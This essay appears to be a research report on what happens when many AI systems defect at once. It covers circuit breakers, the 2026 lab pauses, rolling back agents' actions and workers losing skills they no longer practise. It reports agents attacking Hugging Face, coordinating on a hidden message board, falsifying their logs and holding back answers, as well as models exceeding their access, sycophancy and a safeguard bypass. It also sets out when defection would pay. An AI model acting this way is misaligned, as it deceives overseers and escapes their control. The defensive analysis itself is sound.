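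In theory, a system could have a reason to want an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that doesn't know whether an action would be good for a person. Call the unknown benefit $U$. The robot can act, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also propose the action and let the person veto it. If the person vetoes exactly the harmful actions, this is worth

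$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

If an action is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 8 units of harm, acting without permission is worth 1 on average, while allowing a veto is worth 5. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain it is right, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes. The result also assumes that the robot aims to benefit the person, so it does not cover a robot with other aims.

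For now, it is safer to build breakers that don't need the agents' cooperation. Operators can use a separate system, which the agent can't access, to cut off its computing power and network connection and revoke its passwords. The separation matters because the July agents gained administrator access to a service they shared. An external switch still can't reach copies of a model running on somebody else's computers.

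### What should trip the breaker, and who should control it?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an arrangement with most of the parts of a breaker. Activation classifiers, which work much like the probes described earlier, check a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to slower and more expensive automated investigators. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

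In June, staff let a run continue after an alert, but the last rule makes doubt a reason to stop. If everything goes to schedule, the decision comes an hour after detection, which would limit growth to a factor of about 1.4 in the two-hour example. The monitoring runs even if the breaker never trips, and OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

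A breaker could also catch a cascade early by counting weak alarms across many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm in any hour, for an average of one false alarm an hour. If the alarms are independent, ten or more in the same hour should happen by chance about once in a thousand years, so a limit of ten would produce almost no false halts. But this estimate again depends on independence. A software update or an odd new task could make hundreds of harmless agents look suspicious at once, and the breaker would halt them even though they hadn't defected.

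The tolerable number of false halts depends on how much harm each one does. If one trip in 100 is real, halting is worthwhile when the harm prevented by a real trip is more than 100 times the harm done by each halt. Fifteen minutes without internet access would barely disrupt a group of research agents, but an unplanned stop in a hospital or a power company could do serious harm. This is a reason to use a sequence of halts, as stock exchanges do, with a brief, less disruptive halt at a low limit and a full stop at a much higher one. The first halt could cut communication between agents, which is enough to interrupt a cascade but wouldn't stop defections with a common cause.

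Regulators or groups of companies might want a quantity they can compare across developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity to help the industry agree on safety standards and the pace of development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal but objected that the measure leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, and that scores aren't easily comparable between companies. By this measure, OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although they became far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress, much as Spain's relays missed the rise in voltage.

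Someone also needs the authority to stop a system they don't own. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone without asking the brokers. No equivalent exists for AI, although American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Without a shared rule, a company that halts alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals keep going, so a promise to halt becomes harder to keep just when it matters. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

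### The pauses of 2026

Both companies went on to pause anyway. These pauses were circuit breakers that people operated by hand, mostly without a published limit.

| Company and date | What stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | The attack on Hugging Face | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly", other work case by case |
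| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The attack, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Some reinforcement learning | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
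| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No specific incident | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries out actions and developers reward the successful ones. Many of these agents also get access to tools at this stage. During OpenAI's August pause, its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller experiments continued. Fortune (2026) reports that the models had hacked four other services as well as Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously claimed it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety rules.

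The case of Astra came closest to a breaker with a preset limit. OpenAI's safety policy already had a "Critical" level for hacking ability. On August 7, the company announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it imposed stricter controls that left many Astra runs on hold. Because the limit was based on what the model could do, it could trip before the model had done any harm. The other pauses at OpenAI, and Anthropic's in August, followed misconduct.

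The company responded faster in September than in July, when staff took about eleven days to find the agents on the new message board. On September 20, it discovered that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the pause began that day. But one agent is easier to contain than 1,200, so comparing the two cases isn't a clean test of the new monitoring.

When OpenAI restarted on October 1, its models trained without live internet access and practised on stored copies of web pages, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according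 to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This restart was much better than the one on July 7, when OpenAI had repaired only the flaw it knew about.

OpenAI wanted to resume training and also decided that it was safe to do so. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A restart rule would be stronger if outsiders had to confirm the repairs before training resumed.

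Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, and for longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. The delay didn't follow an accident. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which doesn't suggest that investors found the delay ruinous, though one day's share price is poor evidence of what a delay costs.

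The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the state of the art, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to keep a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents such steps as a way to slow down without stopping, since he considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". He had himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and argued that developers should stop altogether.

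A fixed waiting period's one advantage over the other pauses is that it starts without an alarm. But it helps only if people use the time to find problems and have the authority to extend the wait. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' first message board exactly 14 days after it began, but noticing it wasn't enough to prevent the attack.

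## What can be undone after many AI systems fail together?

After many AI systems fail together, people have to replace the faulty models, reverse what those models did, and keep essential services running in the meantime. A company can often restore an earlier model within a day or so. Reversing the models' actions is much harder. OpenAI could switch off the research model behind the July attack, but nobody could take back the data its agents had extracted from Hugging Face's servers. How long people can take to make repairs depends on their fallback capacity, which may shrink as they get used to AI.

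### Putting the old model back

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on Friday, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

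OpenAI hadn't predicted the problem. The new model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It later suspected that several changes had combined to cause the behaviour, including a new reward for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Staff could restore the old version without knowing the cause because they had a saved copy and the problem was easy to see.

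A company can withdraw a model even faster if it isn't worried about stability. On June 12, 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that messaged the model about once a minute until his access ended at 9:59 p.m. The error message recommended an older model, Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

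Users could switch to the older model because the order didn't cover it. In a correlated failure, the older model might have the same flaw.

### Finding out when the flaw began

To choose a safe version, someone has to work out when the flaw first appeared, which may be long before anyone complained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its researchers found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often. The increase didn't seem alarming, but the habit grew with GPT-5.4, and the researchers traced it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality that had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word.

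The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks later training may have reinforced it, since developers reuse some of a model's output as training material. By the time the researchers found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it came out with the habit too. Rolling back to GPT-5.4 wouldn't have removed it. Going back to before GPT-5.1 might not have either, because OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started even earlier.

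Mentions of goblins are easy to count and turn up in ordinary conversation, but a disposition to defect in an emergency might leave no trace there. Investigators would have to put old versions through a simulated emergency or examine them with a probe. If they had a reliable test, they could quickly search 64 saved versions in order of age by testing one in the middle, discarding half the range, and repeating. Six tests would find the earliest version with the flaw, provided that the flaw never disappeared after it first arose. But one wrong result could send them to the wrong half, and they might then restore a model that would fail again.

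Rollback therefore needs some of the tools that forecasters want, but under easier conditions, because after a failure investigators know what they are looking for and can replay the situation that caused it.

None of this helps with published weights. A developer can release a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep running it. Roetzer made this point in a Marketing AI Institute article about GPT-4o, which OpenAI could restore for everyone only because it ran the model on computers it controlled.

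### Reversing what an agent did

Restoring the old GPT-4o did not help people who had already acted on the sycophantic version's advice. The problem is larger with agents, because they act on the world directly. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context (the text and notes it works from) from the state of the outside world. Operators can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but they can only partly restore the outside world.

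Suppose an agent handles complaints for an online shop and wrongly concludes that a customer has sent back a laptop. It changes the order in the shop's database from "delivered" to "returned", refunds the customer \$900, and emails them that the money is on its way. Someone notices the mistake forty minutes later.

The simplest remedy is a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything as it was at one moment. The shop could restore its database from a copy made before the agent started work. That would correct the order but also delete every order other customers had placed in the past forty minutes. If the shop restored the agent to the same moment, the agent would have no record of the refund and might send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, warns that a restored memory can look correct even though an action outside it has happened twice.

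A transaction log is more precise. Before each change, the system records what it will change and the old value, so staff can find the one wrong order and set it back to "delivered" without touching the others. This works well if no person or program has used the wrong value yet. If a warehouse program has read "returned", added a laptop to the stock and sold it to someone else, staff have to trace that mistake too.

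The shop can't delete a payment from the customer's bank account. It can only take a compensating action, a new action that counteracts the old one, such as asking for the \$900 back, though the customer may have spent it. The shop can send a message correcting the email, but the customer has already read the original and may have bought another laptop because of it.

Database engineers have a standard way to organise such repairs, called the saga pattern, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Each step $T_i$ comes with a compensating action $C_i$. If the shop's agent has completed

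$$T_1 \text{ (order)}, \quad T_2 \text{ (payment)}, \quad T_3 \text{ (email)},$$

then the system runs $C_3$, $C_2$ and $C_1$, in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A careful designer would also put the steps that are hardest to undo last and delay them. Had the shop held all refunds and emails for an hour, the whole mistake would have cost it one edit to a database, and nobody would have had to predict it.

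### How well does undo work in practice?

Researchers have built several undo systems for agents. An early design, *GoEX* (2024), copies an email before deleting it so that the user can get it back. SagaLLM, according to *POLAR*, prepares compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that lists completed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, which should make the agent less likely to repeat it.

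There is little evidence of how well any of this works. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents*, 27 dealt with rollback, and none measured recovery. Database engineers routinely measure how long a recovery takes and how much recent work it loses, and *Always-On Agents* recommends that researchers do the same for agents.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how recoverable their effects are. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they put 115, or 57%, in the least recoverable class. That figure depends heavily on judgement. They drafted the labels with AI help. They also classed each tool by its broadest effect, so an ordinary use may be easier to reverse. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, he agreed with 75 of the labels and moved 67 to a less recoverable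 class.

They also tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had edited it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. A program that compared and merged the versions kept that work if the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to sort out. In a database test, removing a table that an agent had created also removed a row that someone else had since added to it. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

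An operator can require approval before any action that can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of agents under attack and picked out 29 runs in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule requiring approval before any action that changed something would have paused 18 of them. Their own rule, which also treats sending anything out as irreversible once the agent has read data, would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have led to 1,904 requests for approval, only nine more than the first rule. But it caught the other 11 harmful runs only because it counted a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and a replay can't show what people would have approved.

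These tests mostly involved one agent and a handful of changes. Suppose instead that 1,000 agents each make 200 changes a day and nobody notices a problem for two days. Even if software can reverse 99% of the 400,000 changes, people have to deal with the other 4,000, which at 15 minutes each is 1,000 hours of work. Many of those cases will depend on one another, because agents will have acted on one another's mistakes. An undo agent that runs on the faulty model is no help. The logs also have to be kept where the working agents can't alter them, because some of the agents in July had falsified records of their own activity.

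In the shop example, the money can't be returned unless the bank cooperates. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared "rollback infrastructure" for such cases, which would include ways to void or undo an agent's actions and a way for people to request this. If agents often made mistaken payments, for instance, the people affected could have them reversed. The hard part may be deciding who can make a request, since the power to void other people's payments would be as useful to a thief or a defecting agent as to a victim.

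Users also need to know which steps an undo button can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that previews which steps it will restore and marks those it can't, to avoid what it calls a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

### Seventy-eight minutes of bad software

The largest recent test of recovery came from a faulty software update, not misbehaving AI. On July 19, 2024, the computer-security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed Windows computers. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the update was available from 04:09 UTC until the company reverted it at 05:27. By then, more than eight million devices had crashed.

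Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't received it but didn't repair the others. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* reports that people had to fix every affected machine by hand and were still doing so four days later. If each of 8.5 million machines took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the job would take 2.1 million hours, or a 40-hour week for about 53,000 people.

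CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) tracked the recovery by comparing the number of Windows machines running its software with the number before the update. By the afternoon of July 24, Pacific time, more than 97% were back online. The figure reached about 99% on July 29, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation. That was nearly eleven days after the company withdrew the update, or about 200 times as long as the update had been available.

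Some customers also recovered faster than others. The Hacker News (2024) reports that Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights and put its losses at about \$500 million. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Both denied responsibility for the length of the disruption and said Delta had turned down their offers of help.

This failure had a common cause and was in some ways easy to repair. People knew the fault within hours, the same fix worked everywhere, and the broken machines did nothing while people fixed them. After a defection, each system might have done something different, and some might still be running.

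### Doing the work without AI

While the AI systems are being repaired, people have to do their work. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 scans a week and can read them all with AI, but its staff can read only 600 without it. After a four-week outage, 1,600 scans will be waiting. If the clinic can then read 1,100 a week while 1,000 new ones arrive, clearing the backlog will take another 16 weeks. The clinic can manage this if its staff know which 600 scans are most urgent each week and still have the skill to read them without AI.

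The best-known evidence that they might lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, and used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

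Other things changed between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Allan Tucker noted that the study covered a single AI system and that the department underwent major changes partway through. Budzyń and colleagues found almost no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per patient. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

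A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a rougher measure that doesn't require a laboratory. The rate was 29.7% before AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% afterwards. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

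The results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That is only partly comforting for someone planning for a sudden failure, because the first days of an outage would resemble the Polish study more than the Norwegian one. Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors were already getting such practice, and their detection rate fell on the days they worked without AI.

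In both studies, people had learned the job before the AI arrived, and the AI only marked things on a screen. Neither study can show how well a hospital would cope if it lost an AI that had done a whole task for ten years and the staff who used to do it had retired. An organisation can find out how well it copes without its AI by switching it off for a day and measuring the results, and it will learn more if staff don't know the date beforehand.

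### Plans for an emergency

Several groups have published plans for a loss-of-control emergency, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, observes that researchers have written a lot about preventing such an emergency but very little about what to do once it has happened. His framework divides the task into response (containing the systems and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand).

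*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes exercises in which participants worked through a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". They settled on rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis as their priorities. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), adds recommendations for developers, such as building security into systems from the start. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control and offers policymakers tools they can use now.

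China may have less to build from scratch. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes using the country's existing emergency-management system, "One Plan, Three Systems", which dates from the early 2000s. One advantage is that people who respond to floods and earthquakes get regular practice, while a team that handles only AI emergencies might wait years for its first one.

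These are all proposals. An exercise shows what its participants thought they lacked, which may differ from what they would lack in a real emergency. The July attack suggests that plans should also cover agents whose developer is unknown. Hugging Face had to cut off the agents a week before anyone knew whose they were, so a plan that starts by telephoning the responsible developer could stall at the first step.

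### Does the ability to recover make defection less likely?

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems defect once people can no longer recover. If that is right, the capacity to recover both reduces the harm from a defection and removes the systems' reason to defect.

A little algebra shows what this argument needs. Let $q$ be a system's estimate of the chance that people would recover, $G$ its gain from defecting if they don't, and $L$ its loss if they do, both measured against continuing to cooperate. Defecting pays if

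$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

A system that would gain as much as it could lose is deterred once $q$, the chance of recovery, passes 50%. If it would gain nine times as much as it could lose, $q$ has to pass 90%. If better backups and better-trained staff raise $q$ from 40% to 80%, they deter the first system but not the second. They are still worth having against the second, because they cut the chance that its defection becomes irreversible from 60% to 20%.

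When there are many systems, a greater capacity to recover can raise the thresholds that Granovetter described, meaning the number of others that must join before a given system will. If people can recover from the loss of any 30 systems out of 100, a calculating system has little reason to defect unless it expects at least 30 others to join it. Being able to recover from the loss of any 60 would raise the threshold for every such system. This is less reassuring when the systems are copies of one model, because each copy may expect all the others to do as it does.

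The argument assumes that the systems consider whether people could recover before they act. A system that malfunctions or acts on a habit from training will fail whether or not people can recover. The July agents, for instance, didn't wait until nobody could stop them. The capacity to recover reduces the damage from such failures but doesn't make them less likely.

It also assumes that the systems believe in the capacity, because $q$ is their estimate and may be too high or too low. The July agents held back correct answers because of a check that OpenAI hadn't switched on, so believing in a safeguard can change what agents do even when it isn't active. But the same belief helped lead them to attack Hugging Face. A system that believed in a company's backups might likewise start by trying to damage them, which is a reason to keep some of them offline.

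A company's ability to recover is easier to believe in when it is real than when it is only claimed. If a company regularly switches its AI systems off, restores its records from backup and publishes how long this took, any system that reads about it has a reason to raise its estimate of that ability. Internal documents showing that nobody has ever tested the backups are a reason to lower the estimate, and the company's own agents may well have access to them.

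Nobody seems to have tested the incentive argument directly. Researchers could give models a simulated job in which misbehaviour gives them an advantage, vary only the information in the files about backups and fallback staff, and count how often the models misbehave. Models that recognised the test might behave well throughout, so a null result would be hard to interpret.

Recovery capacity can also erode because people rely on it. A manager who believes that any mistake can be reversed may let agents do more without approval, and staff stop practising each task the agents take over. A calculating system that found defection not worthwhile this year could wait until people depended more on AI, so recovery capacity would have to grow as fast as that dependence.

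## How should research effort be divided between forecasting and robust design?

Keeping recovery capacity in step with dependence on AI would take money and skilled people, some of whom could instead be learning to predict defection. One view is that forecasting should come first, because precautions that don't target a specific threat tend to be expensive and weak. Another is that robust design should come first, because forecasts fail when people most need them. A third view, which looks strongest, is that the two should be developed together, because each is worth less without the other. Even then, some robust design has to come before most of the forecasting, because a correct forecast achieves little if nobody has prepared a response.

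### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew a similar contrast in *Anticipation versus Resilience*. He defined anticipation as control by a central authority that tries to predict and prevent dangers, for instance by banning a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to recover from them. His example is a drug industry that can invent new medicines for new diseases.

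Wildavsky's distinction doesn't exactly match the one between forecasting and robust design. Rollback and fallback capacity are resilience in his sense, but a company that runs two different models is acting in advance, even without predicting when defection will happen.

Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because nobody can predict which of many imagined dangers will turn out to be real. According to *Carrying the Fire*, a personal essay about his 1988 book, each wrong guess also uses up resources and leaves a society less able to deal with the danger that does arrive.

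In his view, resilience is the worse choice only when people "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". Even if each of these five conditions had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Before the July attack, OpenAI met more of these conditions than most forecasters could hope to. It fell short mainly on acting as indicated, which a better forecast might not have fixed.

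Wildavsky expected organisations to become resilient through trial and error, and thought they could hardly do so without experience of adversity. The main objection is that nobody learns from an error that ends everything. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why alignment may not allow for learning from mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and later work corrected them without a catastrophe. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe and releases it, the model could do irreversible harm before anyone finds the mistake. Even Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

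The objection rules out waiting for a large defection to learn from it, but still allows practice on small or simulated failures, as when a hospital rehearses a day without AI. As Christiano's warning about patching suggests, correcting small failures may only teach systems to avoid misbehaviour that people notice. The objection also counts against forecasting, because forecasters have no large defections to check their predictions against.

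Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, doubts that people have to choose between risk analysis and resilience. He finds the two about equally suitable for unknown or unquantifiable threats, though some favour resilience for these, and he points out that threats are rarely completely unknown or unquantifiable. Baum notes that the Venetians were both managing risk and building resilience when they quarantined incoming ships to keep out plague. They had to know that plague could arrive by sea, but not which ship would bring it or when.

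### The case for forecasting first

People who act without a forecast are likely to do too much or too little. The research group EleutherAI makes this argument in describing its mathematical model of whether people will keep control of AI. If a takeover were coming, extreme measures would be justified. But AI may also bring large benefits, so restricting it could mean giving up a great deal and would meet fierce opposition. A regulator able to halt all AI development would also hold a dangerous amount of power. A reliable early warning would let people do enough to stay safe without sacrificing more than they had to. They could also share the warning freely, unlike control over AI.

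EleutherAI doesn't claim to have built such a system, and its results show how hard that would be. The model classifies the AI work used to build new AI as cooperative or uncooperative. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, and cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident. On the central estimate, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total, while the group treats 10% as high risk. Either halving the accidental production or making detection and repair three to six times as effective would bring the share just under 10%.

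Observable misbehaviour usually rises with the real amount, so it gives some warning. But in the model, every safe trajectory looks almost the same as some unsafe one, while many unsafe trajectories don't closely resemble any safe one. Seeing a lot of misbehaviour could therefore be a good reason to act, but seeing little would be only weak evidence of safety.

Forecasts also help people aim their precautions. Writing about climate change in *Retrieval, Resilience, and Wild Planning*, Foster (2015) argues that being prepared for anything amounts to being prepared for nothing, so preparation needs some focused anticipation. For instance, designers choosing what a circuit breaker should measure have to guess what a failure will look like, and the relays in Spain measured a quantity that changed too late.

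The argument supports forecasting what might go wrong, and in which systems, much more strongly than forecasting when. The scan Amodei hopes for would mostly provide the first kind of forecast, and Nanda's doubts about proving that a model is safe apply to that scan.

### The case for robust design first

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to stop every failure. If a safeguard had to stop 50 serious failures a year and independently missed 1% of them, at least one would get through in about 40% of years.

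Robust design may also be easier to agree on politically. A plan based on a prediction requires people to agree on the prediction. If they can't, they may do nothing, and if they agree on the wrong one, the plan may fail badly. But people who disagree about the chance of a joint defection could still agree that a power company should be able to run for a week without AI, because that would also help in a cyberattack or an ordinary software failure.

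Mengesha concedes that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. But he asks where the next unit of effort would do the most good, and thinks that accounting for inevitable failures changes the answer. Another researcher can do more good on an approach that matters less overall if few people are working on it.

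Applying that reasoning requires knowing how many people work on each approach now, but nobody seems to have published a count of staff or a breakdown of spending across the field. Mengesha's account of where effort goes is based on existing policies and proposals, not budgets. EleutherAI concludes from its model that the world currently underinvests significantly in safety, but the model can't be used to decide how to split the money between forecasting and robust design, and it depends on rough estimates of how fast each kind of AI work reproduces itself.

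### Why each needs the other

Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) describe Hurricane Katrina in 2005 as a disaster that was predicted but that New Orleans still could not prepare for or cope with. The levees, pumping stations and canals failed, and so did the political and administrative system around them. Boin, Comfort and Demchak add that the toll of a surprise disaster can only be higher, which is a fair point in favour of forecasting.

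Funding for robust design can depend on forecasts. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When participants were uncertain about the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Forecasters who narrowed the range of plausible thresholds might therefore persuade people to pay for safeguards, even if they couldn't predict a date. Mengesha instead proposes that everyone disclose in advance how they would respond, so that each party can expect the others to do their share.

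### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint failure has a 2% chance of occurring in any year and would cause a loss of 100 units. A forecast catches half of these failures. It also gives a false alarm in 10% of the other years, and every alarm costs 1 unit because people halt systems and investigate. Robust design costs 0.3 units a year and cuts the loss from a failure to 60. An alarm averts 80% of that 60 if robust design is in place, because there are backups to restore and staff to call in, but 20% of the full 100 if it isn't.

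The forecast's yearly gain is

$$p\,h\,a\,L - c\,\bigl[p\,h + (1-p)\,f\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the chance of a failure, $h$ the share of failures that the forecast catches, $a$ the share of the loss that an alarm averts, $L$ the loss, $c$ the cost of an alarm and $f$ the false-alarm rate. On its own, the forecast saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.20 a year. Its alarms cost 0.108, so the net gain is about 0.09.

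Robust design alone saves 0.02 × 40 = 0.80 and costs 0.30, for a gain of 0.50. Adding the forecast saves another 0.48, minus the same 0.108 for alarms, for a total gain of 0.87. This is 0.28 more than the sum of the two separate gains, because the alarms now set off a response that works.

Robust design also lowers the share of failures a forecast must catch to justify its alarms, from about 26% when the forecast is used alone to about 10% when the two are combined. If the forecast catches 5%, adding it to robust design produces a net loss of 0.05 a year.

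Now suppose that joint failure is so nearly final that robust design cuts the loss only to 95. Robust design alone loses 0.20 a year. But if an alarm still averts 80% of the loss when people have prepared for it, the two together gain 0.45. So even if one error could be final, forecasting may still depend on robust design, because people may need the backups and trained staff to act on a warning in time.

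The model leaves out the effort needed to produce the forecast. The forecast would be worth up to 0.37 a year to someone who already had robust design. The model also treats the 2% as known. Robust design alone is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a joint failure is above 0.75%, so even people who rely on it need a rough estimate of that chance.

The model also assumes that the failures a forecast misses are no worse than the ones it catches. If forecasters mostly miss sudden shocks, and those do the most harm, the forecast is worth less than the model implies. Only about 9% of the forecast's alarms are real, so staff might start to ignore them. Systems might change their behaviour when they learn of an alarm, or be less likely to defect if they expect people to recover. Expected values also count a small chance of ruin as equal to a modest yearly cost, though many people would pay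 extra to avoid ruin.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

If nobody knows whether a forecast would catch 50% of failures or 5%, the calculation gives no single answer. Lempert and Popper, analysts at RAND, began working on this kind of problem in the early 1990s. Their approach, robust decision-making, is to look for actions that should work reasonably well whatever happens.

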